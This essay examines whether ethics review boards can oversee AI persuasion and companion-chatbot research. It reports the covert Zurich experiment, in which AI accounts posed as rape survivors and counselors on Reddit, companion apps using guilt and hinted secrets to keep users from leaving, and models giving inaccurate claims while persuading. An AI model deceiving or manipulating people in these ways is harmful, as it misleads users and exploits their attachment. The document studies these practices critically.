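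The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment afterward, and the moderators made it public on April 26, 2025. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was sending formal legal demands. At first the researchers argued that the importance of the subject justified breaking the forum's rules. They later apologized, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

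The university said it would investigate and its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. As far as is publicly known, Reddit has not sued and the university has not released the findings of its investigation.

### Two studies that asked first

While the Zurich team was posting on Reddit, other researchers were studying AI persuasion with people who had agreed to take part. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers disclosed in the consent form that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds,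 and afterwards everyone rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Instructing a model to offer facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of the effect remained after a month.

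Giving a model personal information that participants had supplied themselves added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point with any method. The Zurich team had wanted to know whether personal information makes AI more persuasive. This study answered that question much more precisely without profiling anyone in secret, though the answer might not carry over exactly to Reddit because the settings differ.

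*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to research them. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with a nonpolitical chat.

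| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect fell from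 12.9 points to 1.9.

Both studies had approval from the Oxford Internet Institute's ethics committee and from the Research Assurance Board of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIT's committee on human subjects also approved the 2025 study.

AISI's board is a rare example of a review body inside an organization whose job is to test AI models. An internal committee of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set up specifically to review research on people, approved *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people check whether they are talking to an AI. The committee considered research ethics and data protection, including whether the project needed a formal assessment of its effects on privacy. It may be the same board, since AISI lists *RealityTest* among its own projects.

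Reviewing ethics and data protection together makes sense for persuasion research. The profiling on Reddit, for example, would have raised both issues. The obvious weakness is that the government reviews its own research. In the two persuasion studies, the university committees offset this weakness, although several of the researchers worked at both Oxford and AISI.

### Which deceptions does a study need?

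In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gives conditions for research without consent that are much like those of the Common Rule. She adds that participants must be able to withdraw their data once they learn of the research. The persuasion studies involved several deceptions, and a study may need one without needing the others.

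The mildest case was in the 2026 comparison with experts. Participants had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers told them nothing false about their partner but did not say whether it was a person or an AI. The researchers had a good reason, since knowing might have affected how people responded and the aim was to compare the two kinds of persuader. They also did not ask participants to guess afterwards, because most took part more than once and the question could have influenced later conversations.

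The false life stories on Reddit are much harder to defend. The three conditions differed in what information the models had about the author or how the researchers had trained them, and none required a model to claim to have survived a rape. The researchers could have banned invented biographies and kept the rest of their design. That would also have made the results more useful, because users might have awarded a delta for a good argument or just out of sympathy for someone who didn't exist. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life.

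Hurst also admitted that a committee might not have foreseen those identities. In an ordinary deception study the board can read the script, but here software wrote the words months after the review. A board can address this by limiting what a model may claim about itself and reading a sample of replies from a trial run. As promised, one of the Zurich researchers read every comment to make sure it was harmless, but the survivor and counselor identities got through. A board would need to know what the person checking comments is supposed to reject.

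False facts are a problem even in studies with full consent. Felix Simon, an academic at Oxford, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). This distinction is harder to apply when the reasons are wrong. In the 2025 study, an automated checker rated 19% of the models' claims as inaccurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers also told one model to use made-up information, but this did not make it significantly more persuasive.

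The participants got a debriefing, but the earliest ones could not have received a list of the errors in their own conversation when it ended, because the automated checking ran in April and May 2025 and the first study had begun the previous December. They also could not be relied on to notice the errors themselves. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

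I doubt a board would refuse such studies for this reason. People hear dubious political claims every day, so a ten-minute chat about housing policy probably counts as minimal risk.

Software can now check claims automatically, so a board could require researchers to send each participant a list of the false claims they were shown. Such a list would be especially useful because some of the persuasive effect can last for months.

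### Does asking people spoil the result?

The Zurich researchers said they kept the experiment secret because disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and because earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed and might have behaved differently. The moderators replied, in a passage quoted by Willison, that researchers had already studied the risks of AI manipulation extensively and that it was "not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects".

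The researchers were right that a paid conversation can give a misleading picture of ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

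Studies that have people argue with an AI may therefore greatly overstate how much a chatbot persuades people in normal use. The experiment covered one economic policy, so it doesn't rule out larger effects elsewhere. It also doesn't contradict the results from r/ChangeMyView, where people ask strangers to argue with them.

Kalla's design also suggests that researchers can study covert persuasion without experimenting on people who don't know that research is going on. Participants who use a chatbot built for an experiment presumably know that they are in a study, even if they don't know what it is about. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, describe a similar approach in an article cited by Swissinfo. Researchers can tell people that a study is about news consumption in general and reveal afterwards that it was about fake news.

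The same approach could work on a forum. Moderators could invite members to join a pool, on the understanding that some replies over the next six months might come from an AI and that nobody would say which until the end. Members who joined would probably be a little more suspicious, and they might not be typical of the forum. A board would have to decide whether that loss of realism mattered enough to justify experimenting on members who hadn't agreed to it. For a first study it probably wouldn't, because the researchers could see what they learned from volunteers before asking to include anyone else.

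### Who speaks for a forum?

Individual consent would not have resolved every concern, because the experiment also affected people the researchers were not studying. The AI accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, so many other readers must have seen and approved of their comments. Sarah Gilbert, who researches online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals," the moderators said in a statement quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*.

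The Common Rule is little help here because its criteria concern risks to individual participants, and a forum's loss of trust does not clearly harm any one of them. Hurst turns to an older rule that researchers who work in a community need the consent of its authorities. The rule was meant for rural communities, and Hurst also applies it to schools, where researchers ask the administration before they visit. On this view, the Zurich team should have asked for the consent of the moderators, who enforce the forum's rules and see themselves as its protectors.

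The moderators have said that they would have refused permission. That may be why nobody asked them, but expecting a refusal does not justify failing to ask. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were still happy to give researchers data and help, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. The moderators objected to researchers who did not ask and who manipulated members instead of observing them.

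Still, it would be a mistake to give moderators an absolute veto. They don't have to be elected, and those of a forum that spreads medical quackery would have a motive to turn away a researcher who wanted to test corrections. Reddit could claim to speak for its users, but it has commercial interests in the matter, including an agreement that lets OpenAI train models on its content. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich experiment but do not want to end online experiments.

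A sensible rule would require moderators' permission by default and let a board override a refusal only in exceptional cases, with written reasons. Moderators' permission should not replace members' consent, just as a head teacher's agreement does not replace parents' consent.

This approach is of limited use for experiments inside a chatbot. ChatGPT users talk to it separately and have no moderators, so the company proposing an experiment is also the only authority over the platform. A review board that included some users would be the nearest substitute.

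### More persuasive models and dangerous findings

Research on persuasion can produce a tool for persuading people. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change someone's mind most. With its help, a small, freely available model shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly as much as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with little computing power could use such methods to promote radical ideologies or stir up unrest abroad.

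A board following the Common Rule could not count that danger among the study's risks, but it could raise part of the issue when it reviewed consent. The participants' conversations became training material for a more persuasive AI, and a reasonable person might want to know that before agreeing. A board can require researchers to disclose this without predicting how the AI will affect an election.

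AISI's data-sharing policy addresses another part of the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and the data needed to reproduce the 2026 study's results, but AISI does not allow them to share the other transcripts with third parties. The transcripts often contain personal information, and together with the records of how far each person's opinion moved, they could help someone train a persuasive model. This seems better than suppressing the study, because other researchers can check the findings, while anyone who wants to build a persuasive model has to collect their own conversations.

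Boards would struggle to go further and judge whether a finding is too dangerous to publish, partly because experts disagree about the danger. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI now beats the best human persuaders in studies but argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects in the real world. Kalla's results support this argument. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. A board that had blocked the comparison with expert persuaders as too dangerous would also have prevented the public from seeing the evidence that most of the effect fades within months.

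The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators wanted the university to block publication of the Zurich results because they feared it would encourage more unethical experiments on online communities. The university replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings, since the risks were minimal. The university weighed the harm already done against the value of the results, but it did not address the moderators' concern about incentives. Researchers who can publish after ignoring a committee have little reason to listen to the next one. Journals could penalize this by refusing to publish experiments in which researchers disregarded a committee's conditions.

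### What AI companies disclose

AI companies test how persuasive their models are, but they tend to say more about the results than about who approved the tests. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported testing whether the model's voice could shift the political opinions of more than 3,800 Americans. Conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with people, and the effect had almost disappeared a week later. At the end, participants heard recordings that argued for the opposite side. This debriefing did more than tell people what the study was about, and boards could reasonably ask for it elsewhere. OpenAI's published description did not name an ethics board that approved the test.

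OpenAI has also used r/ChangeMyView, but avoided the problems of the Zurich experiment. According to Retraction Watch, it tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's content, and the moderators pointed out that this did not involve experimenting on people without their consent. The models wrote replies to old posts, and testers judged how persuasive the replies were. Such a test is safe and easy to repeat with each new model. But it measures how persuasive testers find a reply, not whether the reply changes anyone's mind, so it cannot entirely replace experiments on people.

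In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its main safety framework, and said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for models and users. Oxford and AISI ran the most thorough public comparison of AI models and human experts at persuasion. Two review boards approved the study, which tested models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

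A company could learn much more from its own users than from paid volunteers. It could repeat Kalla's eight-week experiment on millions of people by adding a few lines to the instructions its chatbot receives before each conversation. In the United States, it usually wouldn't need a review board's approval.

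## Could a review board judge features that make users attached?

A review board can judge a trial of features that make users attached. People take weeks to grow attached to a chatbot, while a persuasion experiment can be over in ten minutes, but boards have still approved several month-long trials of warm or companionable chatbots. Those trials provide the best evidence on what such features do. A board would have more difficulty judging what happens in the years after a launch, when people may come to rely on a feature and the company can hurt them by removing it.

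### What brings people back

Companies can make a chatbot more engaging in several ways. A warm voice makes a conversation feel like company. Memory lets the chatbot ask how yesterday's job interview went, and it builds a shared history that users would lose if they switched to a competitor. On Character.AI, people talk to fictional heroes, mentors or romantic partners, and the story or relationship gives them a reason to return. Romantic and erotic modes appeal to desire, and companies can charge extra for them. Some chatbots also object when a user tries to leave.

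General assistants can have the same appeal. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the newer ones showed more relationship-building behavior, such as joking, confiding and taking a personal interest.

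Companion apps mostly earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, which tend to bring in more when people stay longer. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives it a similar reason to value long conversations, although the company says it does not optimize for time spent.

### When the user says goodbye

A crude way to keep people talking is to make it awkward to stop. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user who chatted briefly with six companion apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, a hint of something still to come, or a similar tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness companion called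 Flourish, did this.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies at random. They could then press a button to leave at once, or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average further time (seconds) | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 42 | 0.9 |
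| Complaint that the person is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept talking, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone answered a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A product team that only counted messages would record those replies as engagement.

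These were single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they don't show whether the messages bring people back the next day. The messages may even drive people away, since in a later experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it. De Freitas and colleagues had a review board's approval for this research, but the companies behind the apps needed none to use the same tactics on their customers.

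### What OpenAI and MIT measured

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's research with the MIT Media Lab, which combined an analysis of real conversations, a survey and the four-week trial.

For the first part, software searched more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. Nobody read the conversations. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. For most of these people, any given sign appeared rarely or never. For the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they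 appeared in more than half of their conversations.

The November 2024 survey drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority in either group considered it a friend. People chose whether to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, so the survey doesn't reliably measure how many users see ChatGPT as a friend.

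*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the trial, which the commercial board WCG approved. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each condition combined a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

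People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Those who could talk about anything averaged 6.0 minutes, about a minute more than those with set topics.

The effects on well-being were small. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, users of either voice had slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text users. The largest of these differences was 0.11 points on the five-point dependence scale. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. Most of these advantages faded among heavier users, and those who used the neutral voice had less human contact and more problematic use than those who used text.

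Overall, participants were a little less lonely at the end and socialized slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

### What randomization showed

The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum. One standard deviation more daily use went with 0.10 points more dependence on a 1-to-5 scale and 0.03 points more loneliness on a 1-to-4 scale. People who had less human contact at the start also tended to use the chatbot more, so isolation may partly cause heavy use. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day.

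Randomization gives better grounds for believing that the voices increased use. That conclusion still needs some caution, because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. If people who disliked a voice were more likely to drop out, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

A voice may harm people partly by getting them to talk for longer, and the comparisons at equal usage remove that effect. A company therefore can't use the results to predict what would happen if it gave the engaging voice to everybody, which is what a board would most want to know.

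The project also shows that ordinary usage data can mislead. On the live platform, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text conversations. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, the signs were more common in text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people looking for emotional contact choose voice. A company that looked only at its own logs might have concluded that voice caused emotional needs that users already had.

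### Do people benefit?

Kirk and colleagues isolated the effect of warmth more cleanly. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to vary its relationship-seeking behavior in five steps, from cold and formal to funny and confiding. Nearly 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

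In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version were sadder when each week's conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics.

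The researchers also looked for people who grew sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of developing dependence. About 23% of participants showed this pattern over four weeks. For every 23 people given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one more person showed it. Among those who also discussed personal matters, one more person did for every 11. The pattern is not a diagnosis, but it is common enough for a trial to detect. The figures fit a rise from about 21% with the cold version to 25.3% with the warm one. Detecting that rise reliably takes roughly 1,500 people in each group, about a hundredth of the number needed for the rare signs of psychosis or mania.

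Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, near the level the researchers measured in typical 2025 models. People also found that level the most engaging, so a company that tuned a chatbot by popularity alone would tend to settle near the point where users get most attached.

Other evidence is more reassuring. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, reports that four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. Some earlier studies found that talking to a companion chatbot relieves loneliness because people feel heard. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the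 warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but the effect weakened over the month.

Researchers can also measure AI's effects by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. The two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw people in person more often, but their mood did not change significantly. Most participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. A board that looked only at romantic or flattering features could therefore miss the effects of a plain, useful assistant.

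Evidence on longer-term effects is mostly observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being, largely because they spent less time with other people. But the researchers measured engagement, human contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't establish which came first.

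### Where the usual procedure runs out

A board would normally see only the trial before a launch, and a month may be too short to reveal some effects. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from stopping, but the benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. People with older accounts may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that some effects build up over months or years. A board's yearly review would not detect these effects if the study had already ended.

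The right to leave a study also protects people less when leaving means losing a companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases in which a company removed or changed a companion, including Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. Posts on the affected Reddit forums immediately showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language. The effects tended to be worse when the change cut people off from more of the relationship and when the company did little to help them cope. People who post on such forums are probably unusually attached, and the researchers mostly left out changes that had provoked no documented complaints. The increases therefore show what can go wrong, but they don't establish how the typical user reacts.

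Zhao and colleagues' participants coped well without AI, but they had all agreed to give it up for $40 a week, so people who could not bear to stop using it would not have enrolled.

The people most at risk are hard to exclude because nobody knows in advance exactly who they are. Fang and colleagues found more loneliness at the end of the trial among people with a strong tendency to become attached to others, and more dependence among those who had used companion apps before. These results were exploratory, and a screening questionnaire based on them would miss many people at risk and exclude many who would have been fine. A board would learn more by watching for trouble during the study.

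Children are the hardest case. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, but the trials by Fang, Kirk and Guingrich recruited only adults. Federal rules for research on children generally require a parent's permission and the child's agreement, and a teenager who tells a chatbot a secret may not want a parent to know. If boards respond by excluding minors, companies will have little evidence about a group that is likely to use their chatbots anyway.

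Barring minors from a chatbot can also harm them. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, after legal and regulatory pressure following a 14-year-old user's suicide. Losing the chats was very distressing for some of them. A board could reasonably have supported the ban, but it should also have asked for advance notice, a gradual ending and somewhere for those users to get help.

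### A trial of a companion that writes first

Suppose a company wants the characters in its companion app to start conversations. Each evening a character would send a message based on earlier chats, perhaps asking about a sick dog, and it would hint at a secret whenever the user said goodbye. The company proposes to test this on 200,000 users for two weeks without telling them, and to launch the feature if more of them come back each day. The research suggests what a board should ask for.

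The board should first remove the hint about a secret. The company can learn whether people value evening messages without manipulating those who want to leave, and De Freitas and colleagues have already shown how such hints affect people.

The board should also require the company to use volunteers. Phang, who worked at OpenAI, and colleagues wrote that users should be told about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. The company could recruit 4,000 adults, tell them that the feature may make them more attached, and give the messages to a random half. Even if a quarter dropped out, the trial could still detect a rise in dependence like the one Kirk and colleagues found.

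The company would verify ages and exclude anyone who reported recent suicidal thoughts from the first trial. It should not exclude all lonely people, because they are among the most likely to use the feature. If the first trial went well, a smaller trial with a clinician involved could include some of the people it excluded.

**Exposure.** The character would send one message a day and none late at night. The board might also cap conversations at 30 minutes a day at first, slightly above the highest average in the OpenAI and MIT trial. A cap makes the trial less like ordinary use, so the board could raise it in steps if nothing went wrong.

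The trial would last three months instead of two weeks. Every two weeks, participants would report how lonely they were, how much time they had spent with people, how much they liked the companion, and how sad they would be without it. The company could still count return visits, but it would agree beforehand not to use them to justify a launch if dependence rose.

Someone outside the company would compare the groups every two weeks and end the trial if the share of people showing signs of dependence was five percentage points higher with the messages than without them. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in groups this large. If a participant mentioned suicide, a clinician would contact them and decide whether to stop the messages, since stopping them abruptly might make things worse.

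**Withdrawal.** Participants would know the end date from the start. Messages would become less frequent over the last two weeks, and participants would keep their companion and its memories whether they finished the trial or left early. The company would question them again one month and three months later. Most of this is feasible, because Kirk and colleagues gave their participants weekly debriefings, a button for reporting harm, and an explanation and further resources at the end.

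All this would cost far more than an A/B test and take about six months. It would not show how the messages affect teenagers or what they do to someone over three years. The board could ask the company to keep measuring dependence after a launch, but probably could not require it.

### Advisers without a veto

Some companies have sought outside advice without letting outsiders decide what they release. In October 2025 OpenAI appointed an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on what healthy use of AI looks like. The council's eight members include specialists in child development, psychology and the effects of technology on mental health. OpenAI said when it announced the council that it remained responsible for its own decisions, and it has not said that the council can block a feature as an IRB can block a study.

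The council has one advantage over an IRB, which is that it can discuss a product already on sale, or the effect of AI companions on a generation of children, while an IRB has to keep to the study in front of it. But as far as is publicly known, OpenAI doesn't have to show the council every experiment or publish the council's advice, so outsiders can't tell when the company has ignored it.

The launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 shows how little outside opinion can do at that stage. In June, OpenAI had written in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that companies are responsible for building in appropriate safeguards by default. Child safety experts responded to the launch with doubt, telling Engadget that the company had to prove it could be trusted (Bonifacic, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

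On October 5, OpenAI held a public discussion of teenagers and AI. The panel included the head of the American Psychological Association, and the speakers suggested ways to encourage companies to develop responsible products (Langreo, 2026, *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*). Three days later, Bonifacic reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Teenagers had been using it for weeks by then. A board with authority over the launch could have asked for such tests beforehand and waited for the results.

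### How much should adults be free to choose?

Sam Altman defended OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for verified adults, announced in October 2025, by saying that the company should treat adults like adults. There are good arguments for this principle. The average harms in the trials are small or absent, and 93% of Kirk and colleagues' participants said they enjoyed the study. Adults don't need a committee's permission to spend their evenings on novels, video games or relationships that are bad for them. Someone who is housebound or recently widowed may have no one to talk to except a chatbot, and a cautious board would not bear the consequences of refusing a feature.

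Respect for persons, the first principle of the Belmont Report, supports the same conclusion. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people examples of manipulative chatbot replies. Most resisted the replies they recognized as manipulative, but a few accepted or even preferred them because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. It would be condescending to assume that those few all misunderstood.

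Still, participants often missed subtler tactics, such as flattery, because they resembled ordinary chatbot politeness. People can't make an informed choice about something they haven't noticed. Their first impressions may also mislead them, since Kirk and colleagues' participants found the warm versions less appealing over the weeks but grew more reluctant to give them up. A company could reduce these problems by explaining the feature, asking people again after a month whether they want to keep it, and making it easy to switch off.

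Respect for adults' choices is a fairly strong reason to allow a romantic mode that people deliberately turn on. It doesn't justify the messages De Freitas and colleagues studied, because a user who says goodbye has already chosen to leave.

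## How well do review boards work where the law requires them?

American universities and hospitals have sent research to IRBs for about half a century, and researchers have complained about the boards for most of that time. The complaints are well documented, but the benefits are much harder to establish because hardly anyone has measured whether the boards protect people from harm.

By 2002 the inspector general of HHS had concluded that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise", according to *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002). Critics have since added that boards focus more on paperwork than on danger, reach different verdicts on the same study, and sometimes depend for their income on the people they review.

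### Mission creep

Mission creep is the spread of IRB review to activities and concerns beyond the protection of research subjects. C. K. Gunsalus of the University of Illinois and colleagues described how it happens in *Mission Creep in the IRB World* (2006), an article in *Science*, and at greater length in *The Illinois White Paper* (2007).

Fear of federal penalties makes boards cautious. Around 2000, federal officials temporarily halted research at several universities, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, but no official penalizes a board for reviewing a harmless study or asking for an extra form. Boards therefore review anything that might count as research and document everything they do, which leaves their members less time for studies that could injure someone.

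Later federal data partly fit this account. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the warnings and restrictions that the FDA sent to boards after inspections between 2010 and 2021. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the most common failings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, so keeping good records would help a board avoid trouble. But serious penalties were rare, and the fear of a shutdown seems to come more from memory of past cases than from current risk. In those twelve years the FDA restricted the work of eight boards. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for research that HHS funds, restricted none.

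The best-known examples of boards badly misjudging studies come from the social sciences. The American Association of University Professors has publicized several. In one, a board told a linguist who wanted to study a people without a written language to have them read and sign a consent form. Another board told a white doctoral student not to interview Black doctoral students about their career expectations, because the interviews might traumatize them. Nobody knows how common such cases are.

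Journalism schools had a more basic dispute with their boards over whether interviewing people for a story was research at all. In *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review*, five years after the Illinois group's warning, Esther Thorson of the University of Missouri called it "a fairly horrendous problem" nationally. The 2018 version of the Common Rule settled much of the dispute on paper by excluding journalism and oral history from its definition of research.

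A commentator on research protections, replying to the Illinois group in the blog post *Mission Creep* (2006), wanted some independent review of all research, including the low-risk social research that the group proposed to scrutinize less. The group's proposal assumes that boards exist mainly to protect people from risk, but beneficence is only one of the three Belmont principles, and a harmless study can still treat people disrespectfully or unfairly.

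The Zurich experiment on Reddit supports this reply, since its worst feature was the researchers' deception, whether or not it harmed anyone. But the reply doesn't show that a committee is always the right way to secure respect. For example, asking people who can't read to sign a form is no more respectful than explaining the study to them aloud.

### Long forms and missing discussions

Critics also accuse boards of checkbox compliance, which means completing the paperwork of review without better protecting anyone. Charles Lidz and colleagues studied 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, which summarizes their findings, reports that the panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88% of cases, but rarely discussed data monitoring or the protection of vulnerable people.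 Half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it.

In partial defense of the boards, staff or individual members may have dealt with some of these matters before the meeting, and a panel needn't discuss a point everyone agrees on. But the law requires boards to weigh risks against benefits before approving a study, and it is hard to believe that the answer was obvious in half the cases.

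*Reimagining Human Research Protections* also criticizes boards for asking investigators to change their study designs, which it describes as typically outside the boards' mission. That criticism seems too harsh. The Common Rule requires a sound design that doesn't expose subjects to unnecessary risk, so a board has to review the design to some extent. A board that had asked OpenAI to test for sycophancy before its A/B test would have been asking for a design change to avoid unnecessary risk.

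The attention to consent forms may not be worthwhile, because the forms still seem hard to understand. In a 2003 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michael Paasche-Orlow and colleagues checked the sample wording that American medical schools' boards gave researchers. Many boards had set a standard for how easy a form should be to read, but their own samples met it only 8% of the time and were on average nearly three school grades too difficult.

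Many participants in clinical trials only partly understand what they have consented to. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 103 studies. About three quarters of participants knew that they could leave the trial at any time. Only about half understood that chance would decide which treatment they got, and 55% could name at least one risk.

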